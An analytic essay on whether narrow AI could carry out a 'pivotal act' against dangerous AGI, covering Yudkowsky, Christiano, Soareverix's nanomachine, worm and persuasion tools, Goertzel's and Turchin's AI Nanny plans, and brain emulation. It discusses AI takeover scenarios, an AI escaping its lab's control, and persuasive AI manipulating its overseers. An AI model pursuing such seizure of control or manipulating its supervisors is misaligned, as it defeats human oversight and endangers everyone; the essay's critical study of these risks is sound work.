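AlphaFold is the obvious example. It is narrow, so its success is evidence that some of the hardest steps towards molecular machines don't take a superintelligence. It is equally evidence for the view Yudkowsky uses it to support in *AGI Ruin*, that a superintelligence could design such machines. He says critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins without planet-sized computers, and that this question has become less common since AlphaFold 2.

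He answers hopes of this kind with the example of red and blue cars. The colour of a car makes no difference to driving, so any method that works for red cars works for blue ones. Similarly, a method for predicting proteins works for toxins as well as medicines, but it is no use for writing a persuasive email. Narrowness can therefore limit an AI to one subject without limiting it to good purposes within that subject.

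That settles the question of deliberate misuse, because a system that could design machines to hunt down chips could probably design machines to hunt down people, and its owner could ask for either. It settles much less about the danger that an AI pursues aims of its own, because being able to design a weapon doesn't give a system a reason to use one. The DeepMind researchers seem to have taken this view. Item 8 was among the claims they agreed with most, but they were split on items 5, 7 and 9. One of them thought there might be engineering solutions that don't involve a highly agentic, general-purpose AI.

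The case against narrow systems is stronger when items 8 and 11 are combined. AlphaFold had a large archive of measured proteins to learn from, and scientists could check its predictions against real proteins. No such archive exists for a pivotal act, so the AI would have to apply what it learned elsewhere, and an ability that generalizes that far will probably extend to many things nobody asked for. One commenter under Christiano's reply reads item 11 as a dilemma in which an AI trained on weak tasks will either be too weak to build nanotechnology or will have learned the general core of intelligence and will kill its makers when they ask it to try.

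Christiano disputes that any AI system would have to jump from toy problems to nanotechnology. He expects early systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. Developers would keep training the systems as they gradually became more intelligent. He adds that questions about how learned skills carry over are subtle, that researchers "mostly just don't know" the answers, and that Yudkowsky's reasoning about them is too loose to justify his confidence.

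Christiano has the stronger argument on this point. No single engineer knows how to build an airliner, and engineers don't learn to build one by crashing a million of them. But he doesn't name a weak pivotal act or try to. He expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, though he accepts that this doesn't eliminate the problem. He also expects people to do less and less of the work in these large projects. As that happens, the project as a whole looks less like a collection of narrow tools.

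### Could a narrow system do science?

If pivotal acts need new science, it matters whether an AI can be good at science without being good at everything. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in another of their 2021 conversations. Ngo's example was first "the village idiot" and later someone at the tenth percentile of human intelligence. Such a person has the same kind of general intelligence as Einstein and a very similar brain. Ngo expected narrow AI to overtake that person at research before AGI was built. He said it would then be a strange coincidence if narrow AI stopped improving at research somewhere in the small gap between that person and Einstein.

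Yudkowsky replied that it would run out below the level of the village idiot. He found it hard to imagine a mind with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that specialised in science and made progress in new areas. He thought GPT-3's fluent paragraphs about economics were even less relevant to scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic. A later model might hold its own against an economics professor by repeating arguments from the internet, but he would still not call that science.

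Ngo observed that this makes it hard to find a test on which they would predict different results. He was right, and it is still hard. Good research by a general model wouldn't settle the question, because the model has learned from almost everything people write about. The evidence would have to come from a system that makes discoveries across a science but has learned little about most other things.

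Some people would create that ignorance on purpose. A reader of the first Ngo and Yudkowsky debate proposed giving an AI a narrow task and hiding enough about the physical world and human biology that it could not plan a takeover. People would use only the answers they could verify or test. Bensinger, who is open to something similar, thinks an AGI is more likely to be safe if it doesn't represent humans internally, though he would want other safeguards as well. Yudkowsky doubts that a system could be powerful enough to invent nanotechnology without noticing that people exist or that it exists itself. His doubt seems well founded for a model trained on the internet, but less so for one trained only on chemistry. Even that model might not be able to do anything pivotal, though, since stopping other developers means dealing with people.

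### One year or ten

Yudkowsky mentions deadlines of six months, a year, two years and, in item 6, three years. In item 4, the most specific, he says that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Bensinger's figures are similar. He thinks that leaving the rest of the world unwatched for five years after the invention of STEM-level AGI would be close to suicidal. He considers three years clearly too long and even one year a considerable risk.

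Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the act has to work within one year. Few governments can negotiate, ratify and enforce a treaty in that time, and a new factory takes longer to build. Many copies of a weak system could still do a lot of reading, writing and programming, but almost everything that needs experiments or agreement would take too long. The remaining options are either things that people prepared in advance or acts so fast and forceful that a safe AI probably couldn't carry them out.

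With ten years, H becomes much larger. It might include an inspection system for chip factories, or a research programme that a weak AI speeds up. It is then no longer obvious that H and P have nothing in common. A weak system may only have to help people finish something they could have done anyway.

But a slow plan has time to work only if other developers need about as long to build a dangerous AI. A ten-year plan is useless if they need only one year. Delay also makes the task harder, because cheaper hardware and better published methods let more groups build such an AI. A measure that would have stopped a handful of large companies might not stop a few thousand small groups.

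The argument also depends on when the countdown starts. Yudkowsky counts from the moment the leading developer has an AGI that could destroy the world. Weak systems by definition exist before then, so people can put them to work earlier. This changes little if the gap is a few months, but if it is many years, the deadline in item 7 is the wrong one for judging what a weak system could do. Christiano expects AI to help with research in a small way well before it can double the pace of research, which suggests the gap is long enough to be useful.

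Yudkowsky accepted the general point some years before he wrote *AGI Ruin*. A commenter on *Relevant limited AI*, an Arbital page where he asks for proposals, observed that the standard for a useful limited AI depends on how quickly AI improves. The commenter added that a safe system that costs ten times as much to run as an unsafe one might be valuable, but only alongside very good coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he would need to flag the dependence on the speed of progress. His flat denial in item 7 of *AGI Ruin* does not mention that dependence.

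### Proving a negative

Readers of the list asked how anyone could be so sure that no weak pivotal act exists, given how hard it is to prove that something doesn't exist. Yudkowsky answers that there is no reason why one should exist. Preventing every other AGI would be an enormous change to the world, and changes that large usually take a lot of power.

One reader gave a more concrete reply: a pivotal act has to defeat the plans of every other laboratory, and an AI that could do that could also defeat the plans of the laboratory that built it, including that laboratory's control over its own data centre. This argument is strong against an AI that breaks into computers or outwits people, but weak against a pivotal act that relies on a bottleneck, such as the few factories that make the best chips, or on a defence that protects everyone. For example, helping inspectors recognise a forbidden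 chip doesn't give a system the ability to escape from them.

Another reply was that an AI weak enough to be safe can do only what a committed group of people could do without it. This repeats the first premise of the three-set argument in the broad form that AlphaFold refutes.

On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky described several kinds of limited AI that would interest him, such as one whose goal was unusually easy to specify, one that ran on a known algorithm and never improved itself, or one with so few options that people could foresee them all. He said that finding a way to use such an AI to help prevent catastrophe was an open problem. By 2022 he had concluded that no such use existed.

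The more thorough the search for a weak pivotal act has been, the more strongly its failure suggests that none exists. Someone who starts at even odds that there is one should lower her estimate to about 17% if she thinks the people looking had an 80% chance of finding it if it existed, but only to about 44% if she thinks they had a 20% chance. The search so far has involved a small community, much of which was looking for a single decisive action, and some possible acts depend on systems that nobody has built, so a chance nearer 20% than 80% seems more reasonable.

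Some people who dislike pivotal acts still think Yudkowsky is right about weak ones. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch quotes Yudkowsky's item 7 and says he believes it is correct. The *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* replaces "pivotal act" with "AI defense system" to leave the form of the defence more open, but maintains that the defence needs a highly capable, aligned AI.

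Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, with the work spread over many institutions. The three-set argument misses this possibility because it considers tasks one at a time. A hundred tasks might each be safe for a weak system and not pivotal alone, but together they might stop every dangerous project. As with Drexler's services, the danger returns if an AI coordinates the tasks. If people coordinate them, the plan depends on the cooperation that Yudkowsky expects to fail.

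## Plans that use narrow AI for force, surveillance or persuasion

A group that can't count on other developers to cooperate could disable their equipment, monitor them closely enough that no one could build an AGI in secret, or change their minds. People have proposed using an AI that is extremely good at one thing for each of these. The main proposals come from a forum post, a magazine essay and an online manuscript. None is an engineering plan, but they are specific enough to examine, unlike the alternative to burning GPUs that Yudkowsky declined to name.

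### Three tools for one operator

The LessWrong post *Three Minimum Pivotal Acts Possible by Narrow AI*, written by Soareverix when GPT-3 was still a recent model, imagines a fairly simple tool AI, comparable to GPT-3 or the image generator DALL-E 2, with one superhuman skill. One person would use it to hold back the AI laboratories, then gather a team of researchers to solve alignment without pressure from rivals.

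One version of the tool builds and controls nanomachines that copy themselves and can turn any material into anything else. The operator orders the tool to take apart the equipment in every AI laboratory on Earth. It also supplies medical technology that keeps the operator alive for the centuries the alignment research might take. Soareverix thinks it very unlikely that anyone will create such a tool, because the machines would be hard to build and just as hard to control.

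Another version is a computer worm directed by an AI. The worm uses the computing power of each machine it infects to become more capable, until human security teams can't keep up. Whoever runs it then controls every computer in the world, and can destroy the ones that AI laboratories use and put the rest to work on other problems. Soareverix considers this moderately likely and was surprised that AI-powered break-ins weren't happening already.

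In the last version, the AI writes text that can convince almost anyone of almost anything, and the operator uses it to persuade the whole world that alignment matters. Soareverix rates this as moderately likely too, because a developer could train a model to write posts that readers upvote and then set alignment as the topic. Soareverix doesn't explain how agreement would end dangerous projects. Presumably developers would stop voluntarily, or voters would get their governments to stop them.

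Soareverix acknowledges that these plans move the alignment problem from the AI to its operator, who must have good intentions and get the tool before anyone builds an AGI. Soareverix accepts that so much power might corrupt the operator, but doubts that it would corrupt them enough to destroy the human race. That is not very reassuring, because an operator could do terrible things that fall short of extinction. The plans also don't ensure that the person who gets the tool cares about alignment.

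### Whether such a tool would be narrow, and whether it would come first

One commenter on the post objected that Soareverix was actually asking for a superintelligent AGI in all three cases. Each task involves many different practical problems, and a system has to pursue a goal consistently to solve them. GPT-3 had no lasting memory or aims, so the commenter thought that nothing like it could invent nanotechnology, beat every security expert or convince everybody. Training a system to act coherently in the world would also give it values, the commenter argued, because values improve performance, as they did for our ancestors. If the developers failed to supply good values, the system would end up with others.

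This objection is convincing for nanotechnology and the worm. A narrow system might design the tiny machines, much as AlphaFold predicts proteins, but somebody or something also has to guide them to every laboratory, tell a laboratory from a hospital, and respond when people fight back. With a worm, defenders change their defences as it spreads. The objection is weaker for persuasion, where the system only has to write.

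According to a separate comment, by the time anyone had built a specialist with only the abilities a pivotal act requires, somebody else would have built a general superintelligence too strong for the specialist to stop. The commenter added that developers would need to align the specialist anyway, to keep it from killing them, and would be more likely to succeed by working on alignment directly.

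Soareverix answered that narrow superintelligence might come before AGI in other fields, just as AlphaGo, which played only Go, came before MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered several games without being given their rules. Soareverix also argued that if an unaligned AGI were about to arrive, using a narrow system to delay it might be the better gamble. By the end of the exchange, though, Soareverix had largely accepted that a narrow superintelligence probably can't exist.

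AlphaGo is a narrow superintelligence, but few of the tasks that might stop a rival laboratory have fixed rules and allow unlimited practice, as Go does. Developers may well get better results on them from a general model.

### Persuasion in practice

Researchers have now measured how well language models argue, and the results are more impressive than Yudkowsky's dismissive example of GPT-4 on Twitter suggests.

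*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that the persuader hadn't caused.

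The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers had typically had around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

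| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. Of the 275 people whom Hackenburg and colleagues assessed individually, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

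The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

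The last experiment tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

This is good evidence that current models argue better than skilled people do, at least by text and with strangers, but much weaker evidence that they could change what states do. The AI moved people by about 13 points out of 100, which is far short of fully convincing them, and most of the change didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4,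 which is indistinguishable from zero. A follow-up to the donation experiment, after about four and a half months, found no detectable effect from either.

A campaign would therefore have to keep talking to people. One 14-minute conversation with each adult in a country of 50 million adults would take almost 12 million hours of their time. Running the AI would cost little, but the study's participants were paid volunteers, and most voters would not have that reason to stay in the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

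Even a lasting change in public opinion might not change policy. Some governments don't answer to voters, and others might restrict private companies while exempting their own military. The plan has to work in every country that could host a dangerous project. It also has to persuade people such as an executive who has spent billions on data centres or a minister who believes a hostile country is about to take the lead, and they have far more at stake than someone taking an online survey. A campaign that stresses how powerful AI could become might even encourage them to build it faster.

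Hackenburg and colleagues think that if the opponents of restraint have equally good systems, power may pass to the companies that supply the systems, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for. A few suppliers that all favoured restraint could in principle tilt the debate, but they would be campaigning for limits on their own business.

Persuasion looks more useful if the aim is modest. A few members may decide a vote in a legislature, and a government already inclined to act may need only a little more public support. But in these cases, politicians and officials would take most of the necessary actions.

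The study also used general-purpose models rather than narrow ones. The researchers told six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which persuasion strategy to follow. Soareverix was right that persuasive skill would arrive early, but it arrived as one of many skills in general models. These models could act only through words, but they had a goal about the world because they were instructed to change somebody's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with bad aims could use the same skill on the people who check it. A persuader strong enough to be pivotal would therefore be especially hard to supervise.

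### Taking over computers

The operator of a worm that controlled the world's computers would not need anyone's agreement. But the system in Soareverix's post is narrow only in that it specialises in computers. It grows more capable as it spreads across machines that its operator doesn't own and may be unable to switch off. If it had the wrong goals, the result would be close to the catastrophe that a pivotal act is supposed to prevent.

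It is also hard to see how a non-agentic system could break into a well-defended network, because the attack takes many steps and the attacker has to choose each one based on what the last one revealed. Developers and governments test AI for this sort of work by running general language models in a loop with tools, a setup that has every component of agency. An agent free enough to find its own way through an unfamiliar network can also attack targets its operator didn't choose.

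A more limited tool could examine software and report weaknesses to human experts. It would not need goals about the world or the power to act, so it would be much less likely to get out of control. But people would have to carry out the attack, and a small team could hardly attack every AI laboratory at once. The laboratories could also use such a tool to find and fix their own weaknesses.

Even the worm probably would not stop everybody. It could not easily reach computers kept off the internet, or spare chips in a warehouse. Soareverix mentions Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, as a precedent. But Stuxnet was designed for one kind of equipment at one site, and Iran kept enriching uranium afterwards. An operator who wanted decades for alignment research would have to keep control of the world's computers throughout, while governments tried to take them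 back or replace them.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Surveillance is an alternative to destroying laboratories. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel suggested putting an AGI in charge of it. The AGI would be smarter than people but not overwhelmingly so, though he compared the difference to the gap between humans and apes. It would have access to surveillance networks worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would have instructions to prevent any technology that threatened its mission, help end disease and scarcity, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, people would work out how to build that successor safely.

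He argues that nobody can halt technological progress, which lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage and is becoming too fast for people to monitor. He thinks permanent restrictions would be undesirable, and that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent. So he proposes building the nanny first. Setting it up would take either one group acting without permission or more cooperation between powerful governments than existed when he wrote.

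The nanny has every part of agency and is safe only if it has the right goals. According to a summary on LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued that programmers would have to solve most or all of the problems of making a friendly AI to build a safe nanny. If so, the nanny wouldn't give people more time to solve them.

Goertzel argues that the task is easier than that. His design strongly inhibits the AI nanny from changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything a large majority of people would oppose. He sees no reason why the nanny would become selfish, since "power corrupts" describes human psychology. He also believes the standard argument that AI systems will seek power applies mainly to systems competing with rivals of similar strength, and the nanny would have none.

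This last reply is weak, because a system told to end disease and scarcity has plenty of use for extra resources even without rivals. Goertzel admits that he has no perfect way to specify the goals. As a safeguard, he would instruct the nanny to stay open to the possibility that it has misunderstood them, but he concedes that it might misunderstand this instruction too. He answers "Oops" to the suggestion that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the nanny was switched on.

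He also expected the first AGI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down. He thought a safe nanny might be harder to make if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it represented the world. Large language models fit that description fairly well, because developers train them rather than writing their goals line by line.

### Turchin's narrow version

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, tries to keep the surveillance and get rid of the superintelligence. Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, wrote the manuscript in about 2018. He accepts that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the problems of controlling a superintelligence. His reply is that a nanny doesn't have to be one. It could be a set of narrow systems that owe their power to huge amounts of data and the resources of a state. (He mentions human minds running on computers as another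 possible kind of overseer.)

He sets out four steps. First, a state uses narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and makes sure it has one. It then uses the advantage to take control of the world. Next, it builds what he calls AI Police, a worldwide surveillance system that looks for unauthorised AI research and other sources of catastrophe, such as biological weapons. Finally, it bans advanced AI or lets it develop slowly along a safe path.

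Turchin thinks the most likely candidate to carry out such a plan is the intelligence service of a nuclear power, such as the US National Security Agency or its Chinese counterpart. These agencies can draw on money, data and weapons, and they can learn from published research without publishing their own. Narrow AI might help them break codes, find patterns in intercepted messages, plan military operations, design weapons or influence the public, but people would make the decisions and supply the force. He expects that a state would need several of these capabilities at once.

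Turchin's favourite precedent is the machine Alan Turing designed to help break Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It had no general intelligence, but it gave the Allies an enormous advantage in information. The Allies could also tell they were ahead, because the Germans would have switched to harder codes if they had known what such machines could do. He prefers an advantage in information because a state could turn the same systems into AI Police. A program good only at planning a war would not help find hidden laboratories.

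The software itself could be fairly safe. A program that searches intercepted messages for signs of a secret AI project needs no goals about the world and has no more reason to seize power than a search engine does. In this respect, Turchin's plan improves on Goertzel's. Of these proposals, it comes closest to a non-agentic AI with a pivotal use.

A program that looks for secret AI projects would need a lot of human help. Suppose that a million people have the skills to work on advanced AI and 100 of them belong to secret projects. A program that flags 99% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent would flag 99 members of secret projects and about 10,000 innocent people. A world government could investigate them all, but many innocent people would live under suspicion. Any researchers the program missed might all belong to the same project, since a group that hides well tends to hide all its members.

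The greater danger comes from the people who would control the system. Turchin says the plan could be dangerous and immoral, and that he is describing what a coldly rational state might do, not recommending it. He thinks a state would be more likely to attempt it for nationalist reasons than to prevent superintelligence. Success could lead to a worldwide totalitarian government, or to one whose officials use the system to enrich themselves. Resistance to that government might turn into catastrophic terrorism.

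Turchin also worries that a centralised system may have a blind spot at its centre. The officials who run the AI Police would have the best opportunity to build a forbidden AI themselves, as well as a motive. The government might also need advanced AI to foresee new threats, but developing it would raise the control problem again. He suggests that a less centralised system, in which everybody can watch everybody, might avoid the blind spot, but he doesn't work out how.

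The plan also depends on narrow AI staying well ahead of general AI. Turchin could reasonably write in 2018 that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged behind. General models now do many of the jobs he had in mind for separate narrow systems, and private companies build the best of these models. A state that began his four steps today would probably use them and lose much of the safety of simple tools.

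### The risk of starting a war

Turchin expects any decisive advantage from narrow AI to last no more than about a year. In that time, a state would have to recognise its advantage, use it against every serious opponent and set up a system of control that would outlast the advantage. He says that most of the advantages he describes are not decisive, and that the smaller the advantage, the more violent the attempt to take control is likely to be.

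A state could easily misjudge its lead over its rivals. Turchin notes that the United States had a clear lead in nuclear weapons in the 1940s, but became unsure how far ahead it was after the Soviet Union hinted in 1947 that it knew the secret too. He warns that a state that overestimates its advantage could start a world war. Even a small error would be disastrous, because a surprise attack that disabled 99% of a rival's 500 nuclear weapons would still leave it with five.

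Turchin hopes that a state with total superiority in information might take over almost peacefully, by showing its rivals that resistance is pointless. He recognises that it may first have to prove what it can do. But it would be hard to prove this without losing the advantage, because a government that learns its messages are being read can change its codes or stop using the network. The dominant state would be under pressure to strike while its advantage was still secret, and a rival that suspected this would have a reason to strike first.

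Soareverix's tools pose the same danger, even if a private group uses them. Most governments would treat the destruction of laboratories on their territory as an attack by a foreign power. A government that found a worm in its military computers could not be sure the worm was searching only for AI projects. It might fear losing its nuclear forces and use them while it still could. Mass persuasion is less likely to start a war, though a state might well retaliate against what looked like foreign interference in its politics.

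Turchin thinks that having two superpowers with similar AI systems police the world together would work less well, because each would be tempted to rush towards superintelligence to get ahead of the other. He would much prefer all countries to set up a United Nations committee on global risks, but thinks this is unlikely unless a frightening but limited disaster prompts it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch similarly accepts the extra work of coordinating many institutions in return for less extreme risks.

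Turchin believes that such a committee would still need AI Police. But if governments had agreed to inspections, nobody would have to conquer them first, and the software could do much less. It might only have to compare the records of chip factories and data centres and identify where human inspectors should look.

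## Plans that use narrow AI to emulate or enhance human minds

Narrow AI might also help less directly. People could use it to speed up research on the brain and obtain better minds than anyone has now, then rely on those minds to solve alignment or police AI development. One method is whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a particular human brain on a computer. The other is to make living people more intelligent.

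The AI in these plans only has to be good at one science. A program that traces nerve cells through microscope images has no goals about the world and can't act, so it is about as safe as AlphaFold. The emulated or enhanced people would be full agents, but they would have human values, which nobody knows how to build into a machine from scratch.

### With and without an AGI

In Yudkowsky's pivotal card, an AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed. This assumes a very powerful AI, because nobody knows how to copy a human brain and the AI would have to work out most of the method. In another version, an aligned AGI develops emulation, and the emulated people then build a more ambitious AI that acts on humanity's considered wishes. This plan still requires aligning the original AGI, so it doesn't offer a way around alignment.

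Nate Soares of MIRI proposes a plan without AGI, in which researchers stop trying to build one and work on emulation or human enhancement instead. Yudkowsky also discussed enhancement in January 2025, in Daniel Faggella's interview *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. This route doesn't assume an AGI either, because people would be enhanced before one was built. But Soares's proposal assumes that AI developers stop, which is most of what a pivotal act is supposed to achieve.

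Turchin's working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny* gives the most detailed plan without an AGI. The upload, or emulated person, would come from a volunteer who has trained for years in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, and who is happy to exist as many copies. The volunteer would also have to agree to die, because the scan destroys the brain. After testing, the copies would run a worldwide AI Police like the one in his other plan. Narrow AI programs would record the upload's thoughts, keep its emotions in check, look for signs of mental illness and block unauthorised copying.

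Turchin considers an upload safer than a designed AI partly because it would find its own messy code very hard to improve. He guesses that running it 1,000 times faster would raise its performance only by about the logarithm of 1,000, which is 3 or 7 depending on the base. But he also lists many ways a human mind could go wrong in this job. People abuse power, dislike being switched off and might feel like slaves inside a computer. A candidate who seems ideal might be a psychopath. In the end he thinks uploading lags too far behind other technology, and a government agency equipped with narrow AI is a more plausible nanny.

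### From a brain to a program

Emulation involves five steps: preserving the brain, imaging it, tracing its wiring, working out how each cell behaves, and simulating the result. So far AI has transformed only the tracing step.

Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place. They then usually cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so an ordinary light microscope can show the connections between cells. Better software can't shorten these steps much, because the chemicals need hours or days to work and somebody has to handle every piece.

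Tracing means following each cell's branches from image to image. The biologists who mapped the first worm did this with photographic prints and coloured markers, but AI now does most of it. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Google's software for a recent fruit fly map used one model to fill the narrow gaps between blocks of tissue and another to follow each neuron through the space inside its membrane. Human proofreaders corrected the results, and The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the engineers used those corrections to improve the software.

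Proofreading used to be the main expense of mapping a brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the map another $7–21 billion. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons thinks a map could take about five years and cost between $100 million and a few hundred million. One reason for the lower estimate is PATHFINDER, a Google tracing tool trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons to recognize what a real one looks like. It rejects implausible joins between fragments and cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

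Working out how each cell behaves is much harder. Electron microscope images reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly one cell affects another. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. Researchers could learn the relationship by recording a living brain and then mapping it, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about 1% of a mouse's.

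Neuroscientists have no archive of measurements comparable to the one used to train AlphaFold, though this task otherwise looks well suited to a similar narrow AI.

Brain cells also change as a person learns, but most simulations leave this out, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it could hardly do research. If the rules for learning were slightly wrong, the emulated person might be "effectively drunk or insane".

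Brain simulation has advanced further than the data justify. In 2024, a group at Berkeley ran a model of a fruit fly's brain, fed signals into its taste neurons and got activity that roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model couldn't learn or fly. In the same year, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers had to guess the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the model did not reproduce a real human brain.

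### What researchers have mapped

Two complete maps of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord appeared in 2026. Teams led from Harvard and Princeton published the first in June, as described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. The second, of a male fly, followed in September. It contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

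| Map | Neurons | How many times more a human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), 1986 | About 300 | 290 million |
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | About 140,000 | 610,000 |
| Fruit fly brain and nerve cord, June 2026 | About 160,000 | 540,000 |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord, September 2026 | 166,700 | 520,000 |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | About 120,000 | 720,000 |
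| One cubic millimetre of human cortex, 2024 | About 16,000 | 5.4 million |
| Whole mouse brain, not yet mapped | About 70 million | 1,200 |

The mammal maps are less finished than the fly maps. Software detected 523 million connections in the mouse sample, but people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. The mouse map took more than 150 scientists seven years, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. The human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its cells.

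Imaging the male fly took seven electron microscopes a year. At the same pace per neuron, those microscopes would take about half a million years to image a human brain. The LessWrong memo estimates that 16,000 fast light microscopes could do it in one year, with 1,000–2,000 people preparing the tissue. Such a factory would be large, but not unreasonably so. However, the estimate combines the speed of one existing microscope with the resolution of another method, and nobody has yet built a system with both.

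Experts spent more than 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. An 80-fold reduction would still leave almost four billion hours, or nearly two million working years. Software would have to do almost all of the proofreading, and many specialists expect that it soon will.

### When an emulated person might arrive

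Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, given enough money. He optimistically guesses that a mouse could follow in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, but he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Faster AI might not bring these dates forward much. Schons doubts that its gains will compound across a long series of steps, many of which depend on chemistry and hands-on laboratory skills.

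Even the late 2040s may be too early for a plan to carry out a pivotal act, because Schons is describing a generic human brain that combines data from many people and would not have any particular person's memories or personality. Turchin's plan requires the nanny to be a specific, carefully trained volunteer, and Yudkowsky's requires fifty researchers who remember their research.

The emulated people might also be slow. The LessWrong memo calculates that one emulation would occupy 10,000–40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. It could run at up to about five times human speed, beyond which the chips couldn't exchange signals quickly enough. Fifty emulated researchers would need about a million chips and would take 20 years to do a century of work. The same work would take less than four days on Yudkowsky's card. Better hardware may close some of this gap, but the first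 emulations would probably cost far more than hiring fifty people.

### Enhancement

Enhancement doesn't require a scan or a supercomputer, and it produces a living person whom other people more or less know how to deal with. But the most powerful methods work only on people who haven't been born. A clinic could select embryos for intelligence or edit their genes (germline engineering). If it started today and everything worked, the first children would finish their doctorates in the early 2050s. Narrow AI could help predict which genetic variants matter and which cause disease, but it wouldn't shorten the time the children need to grow up.

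A commenter in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, hopes for results from germline engineering "on the scale of decades". The commenter argues that many human geniuses would be much safer than one artificial "supergenius" and would bring most of the same benefits. The commenter also thinks other participants are far too confident that somebody will build AGI this decade. For anyone who shares that confidence, it is hard to see how a plan that takes decades would help unless AI development stops. The LessWrong memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

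Methods for enhancing adults could be quicker if they worked. Some people put their hopes in brain–computer interfaces. But an implanted electrode array usually records no more than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 86 million of the brain's neurons, and recording neurons doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Nobody knows how much more intelligent a person would have to be to solve alignment.

### The risk of building a brain-like AI instead

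Brain research meant to prevent dangerous AI could speed up its development, because researchers might learn enough to build neuromorphic AI, which is loosely inspired by the brain, before they can emulate a person. Neuromorphic AI requires only some of the brain's general principles, while an emulation requires a huge amount of detail about one brain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind of AGI. Its design would be too messy to align reliably, and it wouldn't inherit human compassion as an emulation would. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as an AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it approaches an exact copy. A research programme that stopped halfway to emulation would therefore leave the world with one of the least safe kinds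 of AI.

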